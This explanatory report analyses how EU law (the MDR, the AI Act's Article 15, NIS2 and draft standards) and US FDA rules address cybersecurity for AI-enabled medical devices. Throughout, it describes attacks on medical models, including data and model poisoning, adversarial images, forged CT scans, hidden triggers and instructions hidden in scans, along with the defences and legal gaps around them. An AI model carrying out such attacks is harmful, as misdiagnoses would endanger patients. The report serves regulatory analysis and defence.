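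Ludvigsen expects the wider notion of intention proposed in the later thesis to benefit patients by improving security. It would mainly help with products that escape device law through careful wording, and would do less to settle which attacks a recognised device must withstand. Foreseeable misuse is the more useful concept for the CD, since a manufacturer must consider what people will predictably do with a device as well as the instructions it gives them.

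### Is an attack "reasonably foreseeable misuse"?

Section 3 requires manufacturers to evaluate the risks from a device's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An attack is not intended use, so if it isn't misuse either, manufacturers could claim that they don't have to evaluate the risk of an attack.

The word "misuse" fits attackers who are users of the device. A doctor who alters borderline images so that an insurer will pay is misusing the software that reads them. MDCG gives the example of a patient who reconfigures an insulin pump and receives more or less insulin than prescribed. The word fits less well for a stranger on the hospital network, who isn't using the device in any ordinary sense.

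MDCG avoids this problem by focusing on the vulnerability. It assumes that someone might find and exploit any exploitable vulnerability over time, so manufacturers should treat every such vulnerability as "an enabler for reasonably foreseeable misuse". The same guidance is more cautious elsewhere, where an attack that exploits a known vulnerability "may" count as foreseeable, notably if nothing in the device's surroundings prevents it.

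The broader version requires manufacturers to search for weaknesses in their own devices, while the narrower one would let them wait until somebody else publishes them. This difference matters because, as the guidance also notes, most vulnerabilities are unknown.

According to MDCG, a known vulnerability typically has an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Susceptibility to adversarial examples doesn't fit neatly into such a catalogue, because it is a general property of image classifiers rather than a flaw in one product. Still, researchers have been publishing these attacks on medical classifiers since 2018, so a manufacturer can hardly claim not to know about them. It could reasonably argue that the attacks are unlikely, because nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious one in clinical use. But this is a poor argument that they are unforeseeable, since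 an event can be foreseeable before it has ever happened.

One could also argue that the law covers attacks without relying on the word "misuse". Section 3 separately requires manufacturers to identify "known and foreseeable hazards", and section 4 requires the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable. An insulin overdose is a foreseeable hazard whether a programming error or an intruder causes it. A manufacturer could object that section 3 requires it to control only the risks from intended use and misuse, so identifying a hazard creates no duty to do anything about it.

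That objection depends on reading section 3 too much in isolation. Section 18.8 requires manufacturers to protect devices against unauthorised access, which would make little sense if they could leave intruders out of their risk assessment. Manufacturers probably have to assess any attack that is already publicly known and could plausibly reach their device. The duty would extend to new methods once they become known, because section 3 requires manufacturers to keep the assessment up to date.

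### Cybersecurity laws around the device

The EU also has a general law on the security of digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, but it exempts medical devices, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) notes. The exemption is meant to avoid regulating the same product twice. Once the act fully applies, an internet-connected doorbell will have to meet explicit cybersecurity requirements, while those for a surgical robot will remain partly implied. When the act was still a draft, Ludvigsen expected it to influence medical devices anyway, because many of them run the same operating systems and other software as the products it covers.

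MDCG expects hospitals to install updates, control access and segment their networks, but it points out that the MDR imposes legal obligations only on manufacturers. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 partly fills this gap. It applies to organisations in sectors that the EU considers critical, including healthcare, and covers both hospitals and device manufacturers, though it exempts most small ones. These organisations must manage the risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents. For a manufacturer, this mainly means protecting its own systems, such as the servers that send out updates or store training data.

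The manufacturer and the hospital have separate duties to protect unencrypted traffic between a CT scanner and the image archive. Under the MDR, the scanner's manufacturer has to state what network protection the device needs. Under NIS2, the hospital has to take appropriate measures to protect its network. If the manufacturer's instructions are vague, the hospital could follow them fully and still leave the scans exposed. The hospital's duties may also depend on its country, since NIS2 is a directive that each member state writes into its own law. Ludvigsen notes that states implemented the previous directive in different ways and fears the same will happen again.

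Attacks that only leak information are largely a matter for data protection law. In MDCG's examples, eavesdropping on a patient monitor and stealing files from an image archive are security risks with no safety harm. Getting a model to reveal details about the patients in its training data would presumably fall in the same group. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) reports that AI-enabled devices will also remain subject to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act under a deal legislators reached in May 2026.

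### The proposed revision of the MDR

The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 would mention cybersecurity explicitly in Annex I. How much this would change is unclear, because summaries of the amendment differ. The software company ICS describes a change to section 17.4 that would add cybersecurity protections to what manufacturers must specify. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026) describes a broader requirement to design devices to minimise risks to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data, including risks from software updates and network connections.

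If the change is limited to section 17.4, it may mainly lengthen the instructions for use. A general duty on design would be more valuable and would write Ludvigsen's interpretation into the law. Neither summary mentions specific requirements for poisoned training data or manipulated inputs, although Osborne Clarke thinks notified bodies may increasingly examine training data quality and model robustness.

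Manufacturers currently don't have to report security incidents that affect neither patient safety nor public health, which the European Commission calls "an important cybersecurity gap". The proposal would also require them to report, within 30 days, severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no patient is at risk.

Other parts of the proposal would reduce independent checks. For class IIa devices and class IIb devices that are not implants, a notified body would only need to assess the technical documentation of one representative device in each group or category, and would not routinely assess more later unless there were signs of a problem. Some software would also move to a lower risk class. Security flaws are often specific to one product, so a careful review of one device may reveal little about the others in its group, though fewer checks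 may be sensible for mature products with a good safety record. Even with a clearer duty, the reduced checks could leave patients with about the same protection as before.

As of 5 June 2026, the member states had not agreed on a common position, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). They were still discussing how far device law should include requirements from the Cyber Resilience Act, and several were wary of the combined effect of the simplifications. The Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, although the Redacción Médica article gives December 2026. The Parliament and the Council will then have to agree on a single text.

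## What does the EU AI Act add, and when does it apply?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the MDR, it explicitly requires protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks on trained models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed these requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by that date may never have to meet them.

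### Which devices count as high-risk AI

Article 15, which contains the requirements on attacks, applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI-enabled device is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI system must be a medical device in its own right or a safety component of one, and the device must need an assessment by a notified body. MDCG (2025) worked out what this means for each class of device in joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, known as MDCG 2025-6:

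| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, in most cases | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a hospital builds for its own patients | No | No |

Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa under the MDR, so nearly all AI-enabled devices sold in the EU will be high-risk under the AI Act. High-risk status doesn't change a device's MDR class.

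The exemption for hospital-built devices is probably the most important gap. A hospital that trains its own image-reading model can avoid both the notified body and Article 15, although its model may be just as easy to fool as a commercial one. General-purpose chatbots don't become high-risk by this route either, because they are not medical devices. The pending revision of the MDR could exempt more software by moving some of it to a lower risk class. Software that dropped to class I would normally no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk.

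The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". A component that only provides convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. The change doesn't affect an X-ray reading aid, which is itself the device, but it matters for a model inside a larger machine. Suppose a surgical robot uses a model to keep the camera image centred. If the model breaks down, the surgeon can usually move the camera by hand, so the manufacturer might conclude that a failure is harmless, but an attacker could make it fail at the most dangerous moment. The definition covers any "failure or malfunctioning", so the manufacturer should arguably consider this case, although the text doesn't mention attacks.

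### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. The full wording is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

Paragraph 3 requires the manufacturer to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This figure is nearly useless for judging security, because the classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues fooled were all accurate on ordinary images.

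Paragraph 4 covers robustness, and its wording mostly fits accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance by having a backup. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the manufacturer must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" more broadly, to describe systems that keep working as intended when someone deliberately tries to subvert their safeguards. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance, and find shortcomings in the provisions. An image that makes a model fail could therefore fall under either paragraph, depending on whether someone altered it deliberately.

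Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It also lists attacks that exploit "AI specific vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks.

This settles a question that the MDR leaves open: under the AI Act, susceptibility to adversarial examples does count as a vulnerability. The list covers most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on medical models:

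| Attack | Wording in paragraph 5 | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False medical articles that a developer collects | Attempts to "manipulate the training data set" | The developer may not know where all the text came from |
| Tampering with a ready-made network that the manufacturer builds on | "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning) | The manufacturer depends on its supplier |
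| Patch on a camera lens | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | The image is already wrong when the camera records it |
| Instruction hidden in a scan | Probably the same wording | The paragraph doesn't name prompt injection |
| Queries that reveal patients' records | "confidentiality attacks" | The queries may look like normal use |
| Forged tumour in a CT scan | Possibly the same wording as for the patch | The model may correctly read a false scan |

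Model poisoning deserves more attention in medicine than it has had. Many medical image models are built on the same few pretrained networks, so an attacker who tampered with one of those networks could affect many manufacturers' devices.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is a weak point because a doctor who alters images to get an insurer to pay is an authorised user of the software. A manufacturer could argue that it doesn't have to defend against its own customers, though the list of attacks doesn't specify who the attacker is. The list is probably better read as covering the doctor too, since an altered image is an input designed to cause a mistake, whoever made it.

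### How much does "appropriate" take away?

Article 15 qualifies the duty to resist attacks three times. The level of cybersecurity must be "appropriate", the technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the measures against the listed attacks are required "where appropriate". A manufacturer could try to use these words to justify doing very little, for instance by pointing out that its device runs on a closed hospital network.

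Still, the law needs some qualifier of this kind. No known defence stops every adversarial example, so an absolute duty to prevent them would keep most image-reading devices off the market, including many that help patients. The right measures also depend on the device. An X-ray reading aid that only accepts images from the hospital's own machines could rely largely on digital fingerprints to detect changes. A program that assesses skin photographs from anyone with a phone can't do that and would have to look for signs of manipulation in the images.

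"Where appropriate" is best read as letting manufacturers choose between measures. The first sentence of paragraph 5 requires resilience without that qualifier, so a manufacturer that rejects one measure must still achieve resilience another way. On this reading, the manufacturer needs a reasoned answer for every attack on the list, but not necessarily a technical defence against each. This improves on the MDR, under which a technical file could omit data poisoning without contradicting any explicit requirement.

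The MDR is stricter than the AI Act on unauthorised access. Section 18.8 of MDR Annex I requires protection against it "as far as possible", which is more demanding than the AI Act's "appropriate". Since both laws will apply, manufacturers won't be able to use the AI Act's milder wording to justify weaker protection.

### One technical file for two laws

Manufacturers won't need a second approval. MDCG explains that a high-risk device needs a single set of technical documentation, and that manufacturers can add the AI Act's requirements to the risk management and quality management systems they already run under the MDR. The notified body follows the MDR's procedure to assess the device, and includes the AI Act's Article 15 in that assessment.

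The manufacturer of an X-ray reading aid would add the attacks from paragraph 5 to its existing threat model, record its measures against them and submit the results with the rest of the file. MDCG expects the manufacturer to protect the training data and the trained model as well as the surrounding IT systems. The guidance names data and model poisoning in its answer on cybersecurity, but covers adversarial examples only through a general phrase about AI-specific vulnerabilities. Like other MDCG guidance, it is not binding.

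Two other parts of the AI Act could help against attackers. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. But the checks on data are mainly meant to find bias and honest mistakes, and might not catch an attack that corrupts as little data as the one Alber and colleagues simulated. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their life. These records could help investigators tell an attack from an ordinary error, as long as the attacker can't alter them.

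It's less certain how closely anyone will check the security evidence for a given device. The MDR's sampling rules still apply, so for class IIa and many class IIb devices the notified body examines only representative files. It may not see the file for a particular X-ray reading aid before the product goes on sale. Notified bodies also need expertise in AI. Those designated under the MDR can assess high-risk AI if an earlier review covered some of the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amending law's entry into force, which means by late January 2028.

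A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so their manufacturers have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

### The unfinished European standard

Article 15 doesn't specify how to test a model or how many attacks it may fail to resist. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply much of that detail. The current draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity for AI systems and comes from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

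The draft closely follows paragraph 5. The manufacturer first describes the circumstances in which the system will operate, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats and the resulting risks. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws have separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. Another section covers threats to generative AI, which partly makes up for the law not mentioning prompt injection. The manufacturer also has to test the system, including with adversarial attacks, and state what it assumes the attacker knows. These assumptions matter a lot because a model can look much more robust in a test where the attacker has no access to it.

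The standard applies to every sector and leaves out conventional cybersecurity, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. It can therefore hardly set a limit on how often a model that reads mammograms may fail under attack. Manufacturers and notified bodies will have to set that limit for each type of device.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to DIN. The next step could be quick because a temporary measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), lets CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the comment stage ends with a positive result. They then leave the comments for the next version, so known weaknesses could remain in the first edition.

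Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the cybersecurity standard as still under development and a related quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Manufacturers can use it to organise their work, but it does not replace a standard on resisting attacks.

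### The dispute over Sections A and B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. The act's requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. For products under Section B laws, only a few articles of the act apply, and the EU is supposed to write the high-risk requirements into each product law later. Moving the MDR to Section B would remove Article 15 as a direct obligation for medical devices. Whether patients would be less protected would depend on what replaced it.

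On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk requirements until standards and guidance were ready but keep devices in Section A. In March 2026, the Parliament voted to move the MDR and other product laws to Section B. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations wanted much the same.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after failing to agree on 28 April. Medical devices stayed in Section A, as the Council, which represents the member states, had wanted. Only machinery moved to Section B, after sustained pressure from Germany, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The Official Journal published the final text on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

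The regulation replaced the Commission's flexible delay with fixed dates. For devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe later gave the old date as 2 August 2026, but that date applied to stand-alone high-risk systems in other fields.

The dispute continues because a second Commission proposal takes the opposite approach. The December 2025 plan to revise the MDR, drafted by the Commission's health department, would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. In mid-2026, the Parliament and the member states were still considering the plan. MedTech Europe calls the revision "the critical vehicle" for what it didn't get in May.

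The industry argues that the MDR already sets rigorous standards for safety and performance. In MedTech Europe's view, the AI Act adds paperwork without raising those standards, and may delay patients' access to new technology. The concern about paperwork is reasonable. Complying with two laws that have different terms and authorities can take a small company a lot of time, even if it only has to write one technical file.

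The claim about the bar is much weaker, at least for attacks on models. The MDCG acknowledges in its guidance that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The European Parliament and Council also list "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" in the Digital Omnibus among the risks that the AI Act covers in addition to product law.

Copying the content of Article 15 into the MDR could give both sides most of what they want. Legislators did something similar for machinery by requiring the Commission to add the AI Act's relevant requirements to machinery law, with a consistent level of protection. Those additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Moving medical devices to Section B under the same conditions would probably protect patients about as well as Article 15 does. Without a fixed date, devices could leave the AI Act before the replacement requirements were ready.

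Article 15 could also become weaker while devices remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit because product law already provides equivalent protection, and these may include Article 15. Limiting its requirements on poisoning and adversarial examples would be hard to justify under the present MDR, which mentions neither. A revised MDR with a general duty on cybersecurity would make this easier to justify, even if it still did not mention attacks on models. The Parliament or the Council can block such a decision within three months, or six if either extends the period.

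### What protects patients until 2028

Until August 2028, protection against attacks on models depends mainly on the MDR's general requirements. Manufacturers must assess foreseeable hazards, develop software according to the state of the art and prevent unauthorised access as far as possible. A notified body can already ask how an X-ray reading aid performs on manipulated images, but if the answer is poor, it cannot cite an explicit clause on adversarial examples. Manufacturers can also use the draft standard voluntarily, and those planning to launch a device after 2028 have good reason to start using it early.

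The AI Act already requires companies and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI. This may help staff recognise a strange result, but it is a poor defence against a skilled forgery, as Mirsky and colleagues found when they warned radiologists about scans the researchers had forged.

Even after that date, many devices will remain outside Article 15. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling new units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. This could include devices for public hospitals, if the hospitals count as public authorities.

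The exemption spares manufacturers from reassessing products that hospitals already rely on. But it also rewards them for launching before the deadline and leaving the design unchanged afterwards. Retraining a model to resist a newly discovered attack might count as a significant change, and the manufacturer would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements. If the manufacturer did not retrain the model, it would still have to deal with the risk under the MDR, but not under Article 15.

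## What do US law and the FDA require?

Since March 2023, US law has explicitly required manufacturers to make many medical devices secure, whereas the EU's device law largely implies this duty. But the US statute doesn't mention AI, trained models or training data, and the FDA's most detailed advice on attacks against models is still a draft.

### What Congress requires

The duty comes from section 524B, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices". A cyber device can connect to the internet, contains software that the manufacturer installed, validated or authorised, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

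In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA treats a device as able to connect if it could do so by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it. A USB port used only for servicing is enough, and a manufacturer can't avoid the statute by telling hospitals to keep the device offline. On this reading, almost every AI-enabled device on sale is probably a cyber device.

A manufacturer that files a premarket submission for a cyber device has these duties:

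- It must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The plan has to include coordinated disclosure, an orderly procedure for handling and publishing flaws, including those that outsiders report.
- It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and it must issue updates. Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks need a fix as soon as possible, while other unacceptable ones can wait for a regular update cycle.
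- It must provide a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

The FDA can add requirements by regulation, and it can exempt whole types of device if it publishes a list of them.

When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a bill of materials lets manufacturers and hospitals check quickly which devices contain it. It is less clear whether the list must include the pretrained network on which a manufacturer built its model. The FDA's guidance doesn't mention model weights, but it cites a definition of software that might cover them because it includes data stored in hardware. Training data is harder to fit under that definition, because the finished device normally doesn't contain it. A manufacturer could therefore submit a complete bill of materials that doesn't indicate where poisoned data might have come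 from.

These duties begin when a manufacturer files a submission. A device that the FDA authorised before 29 March 2023 can stay on sale without meeting them until its manufacturer has to file again, for instance because of a major change. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that until October 2023 the FDA didn't immediately refuse submissions that lacked the new information. Congress left the FDA's general safety powers in place, so the agency can still act against an older device whose poor security endangers patients.

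### What the FDA can enforce

| What the manufacturer should do | Source | If the manufacturer doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a vulnerability plan and bill of materials | Section 524B | The submission is incomplete, and the FDA can refuse it |
| Maintain security processes and issue patches | Section 524B | It commits a "prohibited act", which the government can take to court |
| Manage risks as part of its quality system | FDA regulation based on ISO 13485 | It breaks a binding regulation |
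| Provide a threat model, security controls and architecture views | Guidance of February 2026 | It has to satisfy the law in another way |
| Address data poisoning and adversarial examples | Draft guidance of January 2025 | Nothing directly, but a reviewer may ask about them |

Section 524B doesn't define "reasonable assurance" or "cybersecure", so it is somewhat unclear which attacks on models it covers. The FDA's guidance defines a threat as something that could harm a device "through an information system", by means such as unauthorised access or the modification of information. Altering a scan on the hospital network clearly fits this definition, but sticking a patch on a camera lens arguably doesn't, because the camera accurately records a real object.

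The guidance defines a vulnerability more broadly, as a weakness in a system or its implementation that someone could exploit, which fits susceptibility to adversarial examples quite well. The 2025 draft also supports the broader reading, because it covers adversarial examples and the FDA intends that advice to help manufacturers comply with section 524B. A court would not have to follow a draft, but a manufacturer would be unwise to tell an FDA reviewer that the statute doesn't cover such attacks.

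### The 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The guidance covers more devices than the statute does. It applies to any device with cybersecurity considerations, even one that has no network connection or needs no premarket submission. Manufacturers should design devices around five security objectives:

- Authenticity means that information and software are genuine and that nobody has improperly altered them.
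- Authorisation means that people and programs can only use the functions they have permission to use.
- Availability means that the device and its data are accessible when someone needs them.
- Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can see protected data.
- Updatability means that the manufacturer can fix the device securely and in good time.

The FDA notes that these objectives also apply to devices containing AI, which is almost the guidance's only reference to AI.

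To meet the objectives, the FDA recommends a secure product development framework, which is a set of processes for reducing vulnerabilities from a device's design to its retirement. A manufacturer can adopt an existing framework, such as the international standard IEC 81001-5-1, or use its own. The manufacturer should assess security risks separately from safety risks, and consider how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness rather than how probable an attack is.

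The FDA recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume in their threat models that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages. Mirsky and colleagues had this kind of control over CT scans in their staged break-in. A manufacturer that starts from the FDA's assumption has to protect the scans itself, for instance by having the scanner add a digital signature to each one. The EU's guidance leaves more of the defence against such an attack to the hospital.

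The FDA also treats the exploitation of known vulnerabilities and weak security controls as a reasonably foreseeable failure. This avoids the EU's problem of deciding whether an attack by a stranger counts as "misuse" of a device.

The guidance groups the protective measures into eight categories. The examples of attacks in the last column are illustrations:

| Category | One of the FDA's recommendations | Attack it could stop or limit |
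|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Verify where information comes from and that nobody has altered it | False glucose readings sent to an insulin pump |
| Authorisation | Give each user only the access that their role requires | Changing a dose with a patient's stolen password |
| Cryptography | Ensure that breaking into one device doesn't reveal the keys to others | Using one hacked pump to control the rest |
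| Code, data and execution integrity | Install only updates with a valid cryptographic signature | A malicious update |
| Confidentiality | Protect data whose disclosure could harm patients | Sending commands with stolen keys |
| Event detection and logging | Record suspicious events and store the records off the device | An intrusion that looks like an ordinary fault |
| Resiliency and recovery | Protect critical functions even after a partial break-in | Malware that spreads from one part of a device to another |
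| Firmware and software updates | Prepare to test and distribute patches quickly | Repeated use of a newly discovered flaw |

These measures protect well against intruders but much less well against misleading inputs. The FDA notes that cryptographic authentication doesn't show whether data is valid, so a digital signature wouldn't help against a patch stuck on a camera lens.

The FDA also recommends checking that incoming values are within safe limits. This could stop an implausible glucose reading from reaching an insulin pump, but it wouldn't stop an adversarial image, in which every pixel has an ordinary brightness and only the overall pattern is unusual.

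The FDA's guidance also gives little attention to privacy attacks. The agency generally doesn't regard the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety or effectiveness, and leaves it to other laws. A query that reveals whose records trained a model could therefore seriously breach privacy and still fall outside the guidance's main focus.

### Four views of the device

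Reviewers can't judge a list of protective measures without knowing how the device connects to everything else. The FDA therefore asks for diagrams with explanatory text, which it calls architecture views. At a minimum, it recommends these types:

- The global system view shows the device and all its connections, such as hospital networks, cloud services and update servers.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the system withstands or responds to an attack that could injure many patients at once.
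- The updatability and patchability view traces an update all the way from the manufacturer's server to the device, including any equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control.
- Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, such as programming a device, sounding an alarm or delivering treatment.

The multi-patient harm view has no real equivalent in an ordinary accident analysis. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart together. A nurse can watch one patient whose monitor has failed, but if every monitor on the network fails, the hospital may not have enough staff to watch all the patients.

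A manufacturer could also sensibly use this view to discuss a poisoned model, since every copy of the device would have the same defect. However, the FDA bases its reasoning on connectivity, which lets an attacker reach many devices at once. Copies of a poisoned model would make the same mistakes even if they weren't networked. A manufacturer that follows the guidance literally might describe how it protects the network and leave out the model.

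Devices with greater cybersecurity risk need more documentation. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little, but the same thermometer needs more if it is part of a safety-critical control loop. For an X-ray reading aid that uses cloud services, a manufacturer may need several versions of some security architecture views. Devices in clinical trials need less documentation, although the FDA recommends that consent forms mention cybersecurity risks.

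### Security in a 510(k) comparison

When a manufacturer compares its device with a predicate in a 510(k), the FDA looks at new vulnerabilities in the device's technology and at changes in the environment where people will use it. The agency also considers how the design and test results address these risks.

The guidance illustrates this with alarm software for a central nursing station. If the new software is riskier than its predicate because it lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently identified threat, the FDA may ask for more performance data. If the data is inadequate, the agency would probably find that the device is not substantially equivalent, because nurses rely on accurate alarms. The manufacturer then couldn't sell it on the basis of that 510(k).

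The comparison is less useful when the new device and its predicate are equally weak. If the same small change to an image makes both classifiers err, the newer one hasn't introduced a new vulnerability. Section 524B helps because it requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity for the new device itself, regardless of the predicate. The FDA considers this assurance relevant to its decision on a 510(k).

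A device with a trained model can also have a predicate that doesn't use a trained model. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) allows this if both devices have the same intended use and the AI doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. One could argue that data poisoning does raise a different question, since a device with no trained model has no training data to poison. Under a strict version of this argument, many products would have to take the slower De Novo route. But many AI-enabled devices have 510(k) clearance, which suggests that the FDA doesn't generally treat exposure to such attacks as an obstacle.

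The guidance is weakest on changes to existing devices. The FDA expects full cybersecurity documentation for changes such as new connectivity or a different encryption algorithm. But it lists algorithm changes as "unlikely to impact cybersecurity" if the architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same. For these changes, the manufacturer can refer to its earlier plan, provide a bill of materials and briefly report any critical vulnerabilities and recent fixes.

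This makes sense for a conventional program in which an engineer corrects a formula, but much less for a trained model. Retraining can leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged, even though it is when poisoned data would enter the model. The FDA still intends to consider known cybersecurity concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer could ask about the new data.

### The draft guidance on AI

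The FDA's 2025 draft covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, and its section on cybersecurity comes much closer to the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. It lists seven risks that an attacker could cause or make worse:

| Risk | What an attacker could do | Controls the draft suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add fake or altered data | Data validation, anomaly detection, integrity checks, adversarial training |
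| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged inputs to work out details of a model or copy it | No separate list, though watermarks can help prove ownership |
| Model evasion | Craft inputs that the model classifies wrongly | Adversarial training, strict input checks |
| Data leakage | Gain access to sensitive training data or patients' data | Access controls, encryption, removal of identifying details |
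| Overfitting | Make a model fit its training data too closely | Differential privacy, secure multi-party computation, data authentication, monitoring |
| Model bias | Manipulate training data or plant a hidden trigger | The same as for overfitting |
| Performance drift | Gradually change the data that the model receives | No separate list, though monitoring is relevant |

The last three risks usually have innocent causes. A model can overfit because its developer had data from too few patients, and it can become biased because some groups were missing from the data. Its performance can drift when a hospital buys a new scanner. Including these risks here is partly justified, because a missed tumour harms the patient whether the cause was an accident or an attack, and some controls, such as checking where the data came from, help against both.

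Still, the mixture could lead manufacturers to answer a question about attackers with evidence about accidents. For example, a manufacturer may detect drift by comparing the model's average accuracy from month to month. This works if a new scanner affects every image, but an attacker who alters three patients' scans would hardly change the average. An attacker who shifts the data slowly could also stay below the level that triggers an alarm.

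Adversarial training, one of the suggested controls, means training a model on adversarial examples together with the correct answers. It is a natural defence against evasion but less obviously useful against poisoning. The FDA warns that it can reduce accuracy, as Finlayson and colleagues feared, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage this trade-off.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model, which may weaken an attack that uses only a few records. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data, which protects privacy but could make poisoning harder to detect. A watermark can help a company prove that someone stole its model, but it does not correct a wrong diagnosis.

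The draft also recommends that a manufacturer add AI-specific risks to its threat model and risk assessment, provide a security use case view for the AI and describe how it prevents data leakage. The manufacturer should also explain why its security tests suit the model, with penetration testing and malformed-input testing as the minimum. Neither test necessarily includes a search for adversarial examples, so a manufacturer could run both and learn little about evasion.

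Some of the most useful evidence is in the section on data management, which is mainly about accuracy and bias. The FDA wants to know which clinical sites supplied the data, when they collected it and who labelled it. These records would help an investigator trace poisoned data to its source. Test data should generally come from other sites and be inaccessible to the developers. Testing on such data could also expose crude tampering, but a model with a hidden trigger would pass if none of the test images contained the trigger.

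The draft recommends monitoring a model's performance after sale, but for most devices this is optional. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device require one. It can create such a rule when it grants a De Novo request and can make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. Section 524B requires manufacturers of cyber devices to monitor vulnerabilities, but a manufacturer could do this without measuring how often its model is wrong.

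The FDA published the document on 7 January 2025, marked "Not for Implementation". A guide that the security company Blue Goat Cyber reviewed on 22 October 2026 still listed it as a draft. The FDA plans to finalise it in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. The agency revised its general cybersecurity guidance in June 2025 and February 2026 but did not add the list of AI threats either time.

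### What reviewers already ask

*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in the cybersecurity questions the FDA asks manufacturers about AI-enabled devices, including questions about data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. The questions often surprise companies whose products have only a USB port or whose earlier submissions needed no cybersecurity documents.

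The lawyers give no figures, and their firm advises on FDA submissions, so it benefits if manufacturers find the process difficult. But their account is plausible because it fits the FDA's broad definition of a cyber device. It also suggests that the draft guidance can affect submissions before it is final. Reviewers can already ask how a manufacturer protected its training data, and a company that can't answer may face delays.

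Hogan Lovells links the increase to the draft and to CR515:2025, a report on cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology, published the report in 2025. The FDA has recognised it, so manufacturers can refer to it in their submissions but don't have to use it.

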